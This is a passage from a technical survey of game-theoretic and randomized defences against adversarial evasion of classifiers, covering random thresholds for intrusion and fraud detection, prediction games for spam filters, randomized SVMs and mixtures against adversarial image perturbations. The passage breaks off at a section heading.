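More thresholds can reduce the operator's loss further. Suppose the example also has a limit of 75, with a false-alarm loss of 3.5, so that the operator again loses 11 by always using it. The operator can then use the limit of 50 about 26% of the time, 75 about 15% and 100 the rest of the time. The attacker still has no reason to guess faster than 50 times a minute, and the operator's loss falls to 7.7 because the middle limit replaces some uses of the strictest one. Lisý and colleagues proved that in some games no finite set of thresholds is optimal. They estimated, however, that about 120 thresholds would guarantee a result within 5% of the optimum if the costs behave as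 they did in their data. With 100 thresholds, a laptop found the Stackelberg solution in 10 seconds or less.

Statisticians already had another use for random thresholds. If a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 60% of attacks and one with a 3% rate catches 80%, choosing between them by coin toss gives a 2% false positive rate and catches 70%. A fixed threshold that catches only 65% at a 2% rate does worse, so people often redraw the ROC curve to leave it out. Lisý and colleagues pointed out that this is wrong when attackers adapt. An attacker facing the fixed threshold aims just below it, but an attacker facing the coin toss aims just below one of the other two thresholds, and the damage may be quite different.

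### Savings on intrusion-detection curves

Lisý and colleagues tested the idea on ROC curves from a real network intrusion detection system. They modeled the adaptive attackers rather than observing them, assuming that the strongest attack earned 10, a caught attacker lost 2, and half of the attackers adapted to the detector. Their baseline was the best fixed threshold, chosen with an adaptive attacker in mind.

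| 34 detectors | Average reduction in the operator's cost | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commits first (Stackelberg) | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Both choose at once (Nash) | 9% | 0.5% to 14% |

They examined two more detectors in detail, one for password cracking and one for Skype supernodes, the computers that relayed Skype traffic. The best fixed threshold was only slightly better than one chosen without considering adaptive attackers. Randomizing over 11 thresholds saved more than 10%, and the attacker responded with less than half the attack strength.

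The percentages include the penalty for false alarms, but they don't show how many there are. In Lisý and colleagues' solution, the operator uses the threshold suited to non-adaptive attackers 54% of the time. In 13.5% of draws, the operator uses a threshold that flags almost 80% of harmless events. Those draws alone would flag nearly 11% of all harmless events, compared with the 0.04% of legitimate mail that SpamAssassin's developers aimed for. The solution's total loss is low only because of the penalty that the experiment assigns to each false alarm. Lisý and colleagues didn't report the overall false positive rate of any mixture.

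When the attacker's penalty for being detected was 5 instead of 2, using the lowest threshold often enough made the attacker give up, much as the strict boundary in the 2008 example made disguising a message unprofitable. An operator who can't impose a large penalty, say because new addresses are easy to get, needs to use the lowest threshold more often.

### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Lisý and colleagues took the model's score as given and randomized the threshold. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, considered every possible classifier and worked out which score the threshold should apply to. In 2012 conference papers, they had solved a simpler version in which an attack was a single number and the operator could only use thresholds.

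In their game, a visitor to a system is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. Ordinary users behave according to a known distribution. An attacker chooses a behaviour v, earns a reward R(v), and loses a fixed amount c if the operator flags it:

attacker's payoff = R(v) − c if flagged, and R(v) if not.

The operator loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms. The attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues said the model therefore doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, where a spammer earns nothing from a message the user never sees. It fits fake news or malicious apps better, because some of the harm happens before anyone notices. An attacker who is caught in these settings loses future business.

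The operator's mixture affects the payoffs only through the probability of flagging each behaviour. Suppose an attacker can choose behaviours that earn 10, 30 or 40, with a penalty of 50 for getting caught. If the operator never flags the 10, flags the 30 with probability 0.4 and flags the 40 with probability 0.6, all three earn the attacker 10 on average. Lowering the 0.4 or the 0.6 would let the attacker earn more, while raising either would flag more ordinary users without reducing what the attacker can earn.

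The operator can produce these probabilities by drawing a threshold on the reward at random. The operator flags everything worth 30 or more in 40% of draws, only what is worth 40 in 20%, and nothing in the other 40%. Each threshold's probability is the increase in reward at that point divided by the penalty for getting caught, which is 20/50 for the step from 10 to 30 and 10/50 for the step from 30 to 40.

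Thresholds are enough because the probability of being flagged never needs to fall as the reward rises. If a more rewarding behaviour were also safer, no attacker would choose the less rewarding one. Flagging the less rewarding one would then catch only ordinary users, so the operator would stop flagging it.

With five yes-or-no features, there are billions of possible filters, which deterred Dalvi and colleagues from computing an equilibrium. This result leaves at most 33 threshold rules to consider, one for each level of reward and one that flags nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds all the equilibria of the reduced game.

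Operators normally use trained models such as logistic regression, which score an input by how much it resembles past attacks and have a decision boundary whose shape is fixed in advance. The result also implies that in this game the operator should instead score an input by how much an attacker would gain from it, and that a threshold on any other score will usually do worse.

### A game that is almost zero-sum

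The players' interests in this game aren't exactly opposed, since false alarms hurt the operator and don't help the attacker. But the expected loss from false alarms depends only on the operator's rule, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's best responses.

The operator therefore gets the guarantee that the 2004 game lacked, and can announce the mixture in advance without harm. Both results assume that the attacker loses exactly as much from being caught as the operator gains, which is not true in the password example.

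In equilibrium, attackers imitate the most rewarding part of ordinary behaviour and ignore the rest. If the operator flags a behaviour only some of the time, it must be indifferent between flagging that behaviour and letting it pass, so the attacker chooses the behaviour in proportion to how often ordinary users do.

In their main numerical example, Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker access a valuable server up to 100 times, gaining 1 each time. An ordinary user accesses it with probability 0.2 at each of 100 opportunities, or 20 times on average. One visitor in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if caught, and the operator loses 140 for each false alarm. They chose these values rather than measuring them.

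Their formulas give a mixture that never flags anyone with 23 accesses or fewer. Each limit from 24 to 100 has probability 1/120, and in the remaining 36% of draws the operator flags nobody. An attacker with 50 accesses is therefore caught with probability 27/120. If the penalty for being caught is 120, the attacker loses 27 on average and keeps 23, the same as with any other number of accesses above 23.

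The mixture catches only about 2% of attackers, but it holds them to an average gain of 23, compared with the 100 they could take from an unguarded server. The best fixed limit flags anyone with 32 accesses or more, so an attacker who knows the limit makes exactly 31. The figures below follow from the same payoffs.

| | Attacker's gain | Ordinary users flagged | Operator's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
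| Best fixed limit (32) | 31 | 0.31% | 32.7 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 23 | 0.45% | 25.5 |

Randomizing cuts the operator's loss by 22% and raises the false positive rate by about 0.14 percentage points. That is a much better tradeoff than in Vorobeychik and Li's mixtures of two similar classifiers, where the operator either split evenly between the two or used only the better one. But the example is easy for the operator, who knows exactly what attackers want and how ordinary users behave.

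Dritsoula and colleagues used another invented example to test whether collecting more data helps the operator. The operator had counted only accesses to the server, and now also measured how many of a visitor's connections failed. The operator's payoff rose sharply while the attacker didn't know about the new feature. Once the attacker learned of it and adapted, most of the gain disappeared, though the operator still did a little better than with one feature.

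### A budget for inspections

Modeling false alarms as a penalty isn't always realistic, because a security team may only have time to inspect a certain number of alerts. Li and Vorobeychik criticized earlier work for ignoring such operational constraints and for considering only deterministic decisions. They separated learning from decision-making, which a filter usually combines in one step. They used learning to infer what attackers prefer, then chose how to treat each input based on evasion and the constraints. That decision can be a probability, such as a 10% chance of inspection.

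Suppose a team can check 100 of the 10,000 messages that arrive each day. If spammers never adapt, the team should check the 100 messages with the highest scores. But a spammer who can keep a message just below 100th place will never be caught this way. The team could instead check the top 50 every day and each of the next 500 with probability 0.1, which also takes 100 checks on average. To be sure of avoiding a check, a spammer would then have to keep the message below 550th place.

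Under the budget, randomizing gives the team no extra work. But on a day without evasion, the team will probably catch less spam, because the messages ranked 51st to 100th now have only a one-in-ten chance of being checked.

Finding the best probabilities means solving a linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum of the unknowns under limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the probabilities for each possible input, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion of them. The attacker's possible moves between inputs make the program even larger.

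To make the problem smaller, Li and Vorobeychik wrote the decision rule as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which equals +1 if an even number of certain features are present and −1 if an odd number are. Any function of yes-or-no features can be written this way, but in general it takes as many parity functions as there are possible inputs. Their method estimates a small set that approximates the rule, so the program only has to find the weights for that set.

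They used constraint generation to handle the attacker's moves. The program starts with a few of the constraints, and its solution is a provisional policy. The algorithm then computes the attacker's best response to this policy. If that response is an evasion the program didn't allow for, the algorithm adds it as a constraint and solves the program again. It can stop when the attacker's best response adds nothing new.

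Li and Vorobeychik described the resulting policies as near-optimal and reported that the approach was effective in extensive experiments. Its weakness is that it relies on a compact set of parity functions. If no combination of them comes close to the best rule, an exact solution to the program won't either.

### When the operator doesn't know the attacker

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), Roussillon and Loiseau raised this objection and avoided restricting the classifiers in advance. They also dropped two assumptions from the game of Dritsoula and colleagues. Attackers can be of several types with different aims, and the operator knows only how likely each type is. The gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one can be any functions of the input, so the model can cover a spammer who earns nothing from blocked mail.

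Write U for what an attacker gains from an input that gets through and L for what the same attacker loses if the operator flags it. If the operator flags the input with probability π, the attacker expects (1 − π)U − πL. To keep this at or below some amount G, the operator needs

π ≥ (U − G) / (U + L).

The operator should use the smallest probability that satisfies this condition, since anything higher only adds false alarms. With several types of attacker, each has its own U, L and G, and the operator uses the largest probability needed for any type, or zero if none is needed. Suppose an input would earn one type 200 and another 400, neither type loses anything if caught, and the operator is willing to let each gain 100. The first type requires a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the operator flags the input 75% of the time.

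The operator therefore has to find only one number per type, the gain G to allow that type, however many possible inputs there are. Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the best choice of these numbers gives an equilibrium strategy for the operator.

To carry it out, the operator draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose π is at least that high. Roussillon and Loiseau saw this as a version of the randomized operating points of Lisý and colleagues. The hard part in the 2014 model is finding how often to use each threshold on a given score, whereas here every threshold is equally likely and the hard part is finding the right score. A random threshold on an ordinary spam score may still help, but Roussillon and Loiseau concluded that good results depend on both randomizing and choosing the right classifiers to randomize over.

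The operator can estimate G from a sample of labelled inputs, without modelling how ordinary inputs are distributed. As the sample grows, the probability that the method fails to find an exact optimum shrinks exponentially. The operator can also adjust G during operation, starting from any initial G. Each attack then slightly lowers the allowance for that type of attacker, and legitimate inputs that the operator might have flagged raise it.

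### What the random rule does to card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated their method with 284,807 credit card transactions by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They kept only the amount of each transaction and replaced the real fraudsters with ones whose behavior they calculated. A fraudster gains the amount A of a purchase if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount.

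In this case, the bank never blocks purchases up to G, and it blocks a larger purchase of amount A with probability 1 − G/A. When false alarms cost 0.6% of the amount, the bank blocks a €700 purchase about 90% of the time, so G is about €70. When they cost 7.4%, it blocks the same purchase about 10% of the time, so G is about €630.

A fixed limit of €70 would also limit fraudsters to €70, but it would block every larger purchase, whereas the random rule blocks a €100 purchase only 30% of the time and a €140 purchase half the time. Randomizing therefore gives the same protection with fewer false alarms in this game. A bank that could only use fixed limits would probably choose a higher one and lose more to each fraudster.

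Even so, the random rule affects a lot of honest customers. Roussillon and Loiseau gave no overall false positive rate, but their payoffs show how many purchases are at risk. Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for every fraud. It also makes the bank block a legitimate purchase of amount A less often, by 1/A, and since each block costs ℓA, the bank saves ℓ euros on every legitimate purchase above G. At the best G the two effects balance, so the share of legitimate purchases above G is about

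0.00172 / ℓ.

When false alarms cost 0.6% of the purchase amount, 29% of purchases have some chance of failing, compared with 2.3% when false alarms cost 7.4%. A bank that blocked so many customers would lose more than 0.6% of the sale, and Roussillon and Loiseau said they chose the payoffs as an illustration, not for use as they stand.

The example also leaves out repeated attempts. If a blocked purchase costs the fraudster nothing, they can try ten purchases of €700, each against a fresh draw, and expect about €700 in total instead of €70. To prevent this, the bank would have to cancel the card after a block, and the fraudster's loss L in the formula would then no longer be zero.

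## 2009 to 2017: drawing feature weights from a distribution

The random rules for intrusion detection and card payments kept the model fixed and randomized the decision that followed. In the 2008 SpamAssassin experiment, the operator drew the feature weights at random, but the distribution came from training on random samples of mail, and nobody had worked out whether it was a good one. Between 2009 and 2016, researchers studied games in which the operator chooses the weights. In the earliest of these games, the operator did not need to randomize, and the reason matters for the later game that added randomness.

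### Weights as a move in a game

The series began in 2009 with Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*. The operator chooses the weights of a linear filter, and the other player simultaneously chooses how to alter the messages. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gave the fuller version of the game, in which the second player represents all senders, honest or not.

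Both players work from a sample of n messages. Message i has features xᵢ before alteration and ẋᵢ after it, and its label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter flags a message if its score w·ẋᵢ is positive. When all messages count equally, the costs are

operator: average of ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ₁/2) × ‖w‖²

senders: average of ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, −1) + (ρ₂/2) × average of ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The loss ℓ is a smooth substitute for counting errors. One choice is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)) for a message with label y and score z, which is close to zero when the score is well on the right side and grows steadily as it moves to the wrong side. The senders' loss always uses the label −1 because every sender wants the message to arrive.

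The second terms penalize the operator for large weights and the senders for moving a message away from its original form. The operator's penalty, called regularization, is also used in ordinary training, where it stops a model from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The senders are penalized because a heavily rewritten advertisement sells less. Like the 2004 game, this one isn't zero-sum, and here the honest senders want the same thing as the operator.

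### Why one set of weights is enough

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer considered only pure strategies, so a game without a pure equilibrium, such as the one with filters A and B, would have had no solution. Their game has a pure equilibrium under fairly mild conditions. The losses must be smooth and convex, where convex means that the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. The penalties must be strictly convex, and each player's set of choices must be bounded and contain every point between any two of its members.

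Real words don't meet the last condition, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues let the senders change a word's value by any fraction, and expected the resulting filter to be somewhat too cautious, though less so than one built for the worst case.

They also wanted the equilibrium to be unique. If there are several, the operator may prepare for one while the senders play another, and both may do badly. The 2009 paper contained a theorem on uniqueness, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, and the 2012 paper replaced it with stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature, and the penalties must be large enough. For the logistic loss with equally weighted messages, a sufficient condition is

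ρ₁ × ρ₂ ≥ 1.

If rewriting is easy for the senders (a small ρ₂), the operator has to penalize large weights more heavily. This makes sense because a filter shouldn't rely too much on training mail that will soon look different.

Brückner and colleagues proved that these games have a solution in fixed strategies, but didn't ask whether the operator could gain by randomizing. Convexity implies that the operator can't. If the operator draws the weights from a distribution, then whatever messages arrive, the average loss is higher than the loss from always using the average weights, because the penalty on w is strictly convex. The same holds for the senders, so neither player would randomize at an equilibrium even if the rules allowed it.

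This case differs from that of filters A and B because the operator can use any weights, not only A's or B's. The operator can therefore use the average of A's and B's weights instead of drawing weights at random.

But the argument is about the loss, which is only a substitute for the error rate. Suppose a spam message scores 1 under one set of weights and −3 under another. An even draw between the two sets flags the message half the time, while the average weights give it a score of −1 and never flag it. The logistic loss is 0.31 for the first score and 3.05 for the second, so the draw has an average loss of 1.68, compared with 1.31 for the average weights. The operator in this game therefore prefers the average weights, even though they let every copy through. An operator who counts delivered spam would prefer the draw, and the theorem doesn't apply to that operator because the number of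 errors isn't a convex function of the weights.

### Fixed weights on eleven years of mail

Brückner and colleagues tested two versions of the equilibrium filter, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine (NashSVM), on four collections of mail from 1999 to 2010, each with about 75,000 to 170,000 messages. NashSVM uses a smoothed form of the support vector machine's usual loss. The researchers measured accuracy by the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

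In one experiment, each filter was trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, then tested on either unaltered mail or mail altered as the equilibrium predicts. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with the Nash version.

| Mail collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
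| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The loss the Nash filter takes in exchange for protection varies a lot. On the mailing lists, it loses 0.003 without an attack and gains 0.018 under one, so it is worth using if altered mail arrives in at least roughly one period in seven. On the provider's mail, it loses 0.033 and gains only 0.013, so altered mail would have to arrive in more than 70% of periods.

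The altered mail came from the same model that produced the Nash filter, much as the adapted filter of 2004 was tested against the spammer it was built for. Brückner and colleagues therefore ran a second test on real later mail. They divided the test mail in each collection into 20 periods and compared the filters in each, which makes 80 comparisons per pair of filters. NashSVM was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 65 comparisons and worse in 2. They also compared it with Invar-SVM, a support vector machine trained for the worst case in which an attacker deletes up to a fixed number of words from every spam message. NashSVM was better in 57 of those comparisons and worse in 3.

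This is better evidence than a simulation, and it supports a fixed filter. However, the advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and one of the two methods for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. On the TREC 2007 mail, collected over only a few months, all the filters did about equally well. Brückner and colleagues also found that recent training mail gave almost no information about ρ₂, the senders' cost of rewriting, so they fixed it at a value that had generally worked.

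### When the spammer looks first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, noted that an operator playing the Nash equilibrium has no guarantee against a spammer who can probe the filter before writing. They therefore modeled the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the operator commits to a set of weights first.

The senders' best response has a simple form if they can change features freely. With equally weighted messages and the logistic loss, they change message i to

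ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (gᵢ/ρ₂) × w,

where gᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 when the filter is sure the message is spam. Every feature changes in proportion to its weight. The words that count most towards spam lose most, and the words that count most towards legitimate mail gain most, as in a good word attack. With ρ₂ = 8, the score of a message that the filter confidently flags falls by nearly an eighth of ‖w‖².

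Because the weights determine the response, the operator can substitute it into the cost function and optimize over w and one additional unknown per message. The resulting problem isn't convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum.

The averaging argument doesn't apply to this game. If the senders see the distribution and respond to it, replacing the distribution with its average also changes their response. Committing to a mixed strategy could therefore help the operator, as it did in the example with two versions of a spam message. Brückner and Scheffer didn't explore this possibility in their 2011 game, where the operator commits to a single set of weights.

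### Weights that are hard to reconstruct

Drawing weights from a distribution may also hinder an attacker who tries to work them out, which is reverse engineering in Lowd and Meek's sense. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) addressed this problem for support vector machines. Some arithmetic shows how much random weights can hinder such an attacker and how much accuracy the classifier must lose in exchange.

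Suppose the operator draws new weights for every message, and a given message's score is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. If the filter flags scores above zero, it flags the message with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The filter therefore flags a message whose mean score is one standard deviation above the threshold 84% of the time.

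An attacker can still find the line where the filter flags half of all copies, but a single test no longer shows which side of the line a message is on. Telling a message a tenth of a standard deviation above the line from one exactly on it takes roughly 600 copies. For a message at a fixed distance from the line, the number of copies needed grows with the square of the spread s. Few spammers need such precision, because 98% of the copies of a message two standard deviations below the line get through.

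Drawing weights at random also causes some legitimate mail to be flagged. A message whose average score is one standard deviation below the threshold gets flagged 16% of the time, while a filter that always used the average weights would never flag it. The size of this effect depends on how many legitimate messages score close to the threshold and on which weights vary.

Some weights can vary without changing how ordinary mail is classified. Suppose the words "limited" and "offer" always occur together in ordinary mail and their weights add up to 4. Only the sum affects ordinary messages, so the operator can set the weights to 3 and 1 or to 1 and 3. A spam message with both words scores 6.5, above the spam threshold of 5. If the split is fixed, a spammer who knows it can get through every time by deleting the heavier word, which is worth at least 2 points. If the operator tosses a coin between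 the two splits for each message, deleting one word works only half the time, and the spammer has to delete both to be sure of getting through.

This is the best case for random weights. The error on unaltered mail doesn't rise, and a spammer must make twice as many changes to be certain of delivery. Switching between the two filters helps even though they never disagree on ordinary mail. Few of the words that real filters use always occur together, but many nearly do.

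### Two players with normal distributions

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both players in Brückner and Scheffer's game choose their strategies at random. They expected a random filter to push attackers towards less effective disguises, an idea Biggio and Roli had worked on in 2008. They also expected that modelling the attacker as random would make the learning algorithm less pessimistic about attacks, and so improve the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

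Each player now chooses probability distributions instead of a single move. The operator sets a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and the weight is drawn from a normal distribution with those values. The attacker does the same for every feature of every training message. With 1,000 words and 1,000 messages, the operator sets about 2,000 numbers and the attacker sets 2 million.

The costs for one particular draw are

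operator: (ρ₁/2) × ‖w‖² + sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

attacker: (ρ₂/2) × sum of ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + sum of max(0, 1 + yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where x̂ᵢ is the original message, xᵢ is the altered one and b is a constant added to every score. The operator's loss is the hinge loss of the ordinary support vector machine. It is zero if the message is on the right side of the boundary by at least 1, and otherwise rises in a straight line. The attacker's loss is the reverse, so the attacker pays for every message that the filter sorts correctly. By this formula the attacker also wants legitimate mail flagged, unlike the senders in the 2012 game.

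Each player wants the lowest expected cost over both sets of draws, which means averaging the hinge loss. No exact formula is available, because the score multiplies two normally distributed quantities and the product isn't normal. But the score adds up many such products, so Rota Bulò and colleagues treated s = 1 − y(w·x + b) as normal anyway, with

mean: μ = 1 − y(μ_w·μ_x + μ_b)

variance: σ² = σ_w²·(σ_x² + μ_x²) + μ_w²·σ_x² + σ_b²

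where the squares apply to each feature separately. The expected hinge loss is then

h(μ, σ) = σ/√(2π) × exp(−μ²/2σ²) + (μ/2) × [1 + erf(μ/(σ√2))],

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. The approximation gets better as the number of features grows.

For example, a message that scores exactly 1 on the correct side of the boundary has μ = 0, and a fixed filter has no loss on it. If drawing the weights at random gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5/√(2π), or about 0.2. The loss rises because draws that move the message closer to the boundary add to it, while draws that move the message away can't take it below zero.

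### Finding the equilibrium

The game has a Nash equilibrium if the expected costs are continuous, each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in the numbers that player chooses, and those numbers come from closed, bounded, convex sets. (A quasi-convex function never rises and then falls along a straight line. Every convex function has this property.) To check quasi-convexity, Rota Bulò and colleagues wrote each weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal variable z. For any fixed z, the weight is linear in the mean and standard deviation, which the operator chooses, so the cost is convex in them. Averaging over z keeps it convex. The same argument applies to the attacker's cost.

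The equilibrium may not be unique, because the operator's objective does not penalize the constant b. Removing b or adding a small penalty on it, together with strong enough penalties on both players, would make the equilibrium unique. Rota Bulò and colleagues chose not to do this, arguing that stronger penalties would weaken both players and leave the filter with a looser boundary.

They computed the equilibrium with an extragradient method, which takes a trial step and uses the gradient there to choose the actual step. The trial step helps prevent the cycling that can occur when each player simply keeps lowering its own loss, as the spammer and the filter did in 2004 when they took turns.

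1. The algorithm starts from random means and standard deviations for both players.
2. It calculates how each player's cost changes with that player's own numbers and takes a trial step that should lower both costs. Any number that leaves its permitted range moves back to the nearest permitted value.
3. It shortens the trial step until the slopes at the end of it still favour going in that direction.
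4. It goes back to where it was and takes the real step, using the slopes from the trial point.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the numbers hardly change.

Rota Bulò and colleagues state that the method always reaches an equilibrium when the existence conditions hold, which seems too strong. Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, and each tries to minimize a loss equal to half the square of their own number, minus ten times the product of the two numbers. Both losses are convex, but the game has three separate equilibria (both at −1, both at 0 and both at 1), and the convergence proof needs a property that rules this out. In the 2012 experiments, too, some runs failed to settle or settled on different equilibria when the penalties were at least eight times too weak.

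### The operator's best spread

The averaging argument from the fixed game also applies here. The operator's expected penalty, (ρ₁/2) × (‖μ_w‖² + ‖σ_w‖²), rises with every standard deviation, and so does the expected hinge loss, as in the example where it went from 0 to 0.2. Whatever the attacker does, the operator therefore lowers its cost by making every standard deviation as small as the rules permit. The attacker's cost has the same structure, so the attacker does the same.

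If the rules allowed a standard deviation of zero, both players would choose it, and the game would go back to having fixed moves. In their experiments, Rota Bulò and colleagues required variances between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ for each weight and between 10⁻³ and 0.5 for each feature. At any equilibrium, both variances are at their lower limits, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The filter is random only because of these limits, and the operator gains nothing from the randomness.

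The variance is also very small, at 10⁻⁶, which is a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. For a message with 100 of the 1,000 words, the draw typically changes the score by about 0.01, while the hinge loss trains the filter to keep scores at least 1 away from the boundary. Hardly any message would get a different label from one draw to the next.

### Spam and infected PDF files

In the spam test, Rota Bulò and colleagues compared four filters on the TREC 2007 mail: an ordinary support vector machine, Invar-SVM, NashSVM and their own, RNashSVM. The filters used 1,000 features that record whether a message contains certain words. The researchers trained them on 1,000 of the first 5,000 messages, used another 1,000 to choose the settings, and tested them on about 2,000 of the next 5,000. They repeated this five times.

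They set each filter to flag 1% of legitimate mail and measured what share of the spam it caught. The simulated attacker knew the filter's weights and could change up to a given number of words per message. The attacker went through the words from the largest weight down, deleting those that counted toward spam and adding those that counted against it.

Without an attack, all four filters caught nearly all the spam. As the number of changed words grew, Invar-SVM and RNashSVM caught more spam than the ordinary support vector machine, but NashSVM did not. Rota Bulò and colleagues plotted these results and gave no detection rates in the text. They found the NashSVM result surprising, but it fits the 2012 experiments, where NashSVM had only a slight advantage on the same collection.

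A second test used 5,993 malicious PDF files and 5,951 harmless ones. The features recorded which of 114 keywords occurred in each file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. The classifiers ranked much as they had for spam, but this time the more robust ones, Invar-SVM and RNashSVM, caught slightly fewer malicious files than the other two when there was no attack. A third test used two pairs of handwritten digits. RNashSVM did about as well as NashSVM on one pair and about as well as Invar-SVM on the other.

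The 1% false positive rate is better suited to comparing methods than to running a mail server. It is 25 times the rate that SpamAssassin's developers aimed for, and a filter set to a lower rate would miss more spam at every attack strength.

### Where the gain came from

RNashSVM, a random filter, resisted attack better than an ordinary one, but the test can't show that unpredictability helped, because the attacker knew the weights. In the terms of the 2008 experiment, the test included a spammer who knew the drawn weights but none who knew only their distribution.

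Rota Bulò and colleagues also don't state whether they tested weights drawn from the distribution or the mean weights. The spread is so small that the choice would hardly matter. An attacker who knew only the means and lowered the score of that 100-word message by an extra 0.03 would get past more than 99% of the draws. If the most important weights are near 0.1, changing one more word would lower the score by enough.

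They attribute the spam result to how evenly the filters spread their weights, not to secrecy. RNashSVM and Invar-SVM had more even weights than the other two filters, so the attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. Suppose two filters, neither of them randomized, each give ten suspicious words a total of 10 points, with a threshold of 5. If each word counts for 1 point, the spammer has to remove six of them. If one word counts for 6 points and the other nine share the remaining 4, removing that one word is enough. The three researchers from the 2008 experiment had already found in 2010 that SpamAssassin's default weights, which are fairly even, withstood attack better than learned ones.

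The experiment's settings are a likely source of the even weights. Rota Bulò and colleagues had to keep the mean weights within bounds to guarantee an equilibrium, so they limited each one to between −W and W and tried values of W from 0.01 to 1. They chose W and the other settings by how well the filter resisted the same kind of attack on 1,000 messages they had set aside. This cap prevents the filter from relying on a few words. If W is 0.1 and a spam message scores 1 above the threshold, the spammer has to change at least ten words. The settings they tuned for NashSVM included no such cap.

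The cap may not be the whole explanation. The noise the attacker adds to the features makes the operator's expected loss grow with the sum of the squared weights, which also discourages a filter from putting most of its weight on a few words. Neither mechanism depends on drawing weights at random, so the natural comparison would have been a fixed filter trained with the same cap. Rota Bulò and colleagues didn't include one, and they left open how the robustness of their filter relates to its use of probability distributions.

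Other work on fixed filters makes the cap a plausible explanation. According to *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, ideas from research on robustness and regularization can make a linear classifier drastically more secure. The paper also lists reasons why few people use game-based learning methods in practice, including their theoretical requirements, their complexity, and the time and memory needed for training.

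## 2019 to 2021: mixtures of neural networks and the existence of equilibria

Rota Bulò and colleagues had tested their random filter on handwritten digits as well as spam, and by 2020 images were the usual test case. Neural networks can label photographs very accurately and still go wrong when someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) found that changes of this size reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 88% to 0%.

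Most of the spam games penalized the spammer for every change to a message. In the usual model for images, the attacker may alter every image of every class without penalty, as long as each change stays within a set limit.

### Adversarial risk

The standard measure of how a classifier does against this attacker is its adversarial risk. For a fixed classifier h, a limit ε and images x with correct labels y, it is

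average over images of [max over x′ within ε of x of (1 if h(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0)].

For a randomized classifier, the quantity in brackets becomes a probability:

average over images of [max over x′ within ε of x of P(the drawn classifier mislabels x′)].

The maximum is outside the probability because the attacker chooses x′ before the classifier is drawn, like the uninformed spammer in the 2008 experiment. When ε is zero, both formulas equal the clean error.

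Robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial risk. Experimenters can usually only estimate it by running an attack. An attack that misses the worst x′ makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so reported figures are upper bounds on the true value.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, by Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, gives an example in which choosing between two classifiers with equal probability lowers adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0, and the other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Each mislabels one of the outer points even without an attack, and an attacker who can move every input by up to 1 can make either classifier wrong on every input.

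If the operator chooses between the two rules by a fair coin toss, the attacker can still get every outer input misclassified by moving it to 0, where both rules output −1. But the attacker can only move an input at 0 left or right, and either move makes only one rule misclassify it. The adversarial risk is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The coin toss beats both of the rules it mixes, but it doesn't beat every fixed rule. A rule that always answers −1 has a clean error of 1/2, and altering the input can't change its answer, so its adversarial risk is also 1/2.

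### Choosing among a few networks

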